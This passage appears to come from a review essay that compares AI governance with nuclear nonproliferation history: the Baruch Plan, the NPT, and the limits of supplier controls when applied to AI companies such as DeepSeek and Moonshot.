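The nuclear outsiders were all governments, which could negotiate, accept inspectors or make promises, as India did in 2008. DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies. Washington can approach them through Beijing or act against them directly, but neither company can offer what a government can, such as inspection of a whole country's facilities.

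#### Agreement about the danger

Several works that Hatz reviews contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the shared alarm after the bombing of Hiroshima. But that alarm did not produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Chinese state media made nearly the same complaint in 2026 about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. According to one study in the review, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a common interest in limiting their spread. Nuti's explanation is similar. The United States and China are not yet in a comparable position on AI.

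Hatz argues that the comparison remains useful despite these differences, partly because it can show what will not work. That seems right for supplier controls. They failed to keep ordinary industrial parts from Pakistan and Iraq, and they will probably do no better with software, which is far easier to copy. The controls' successes are a less reliable guide, because many depended on how hard it is to build a reprocessing plant.
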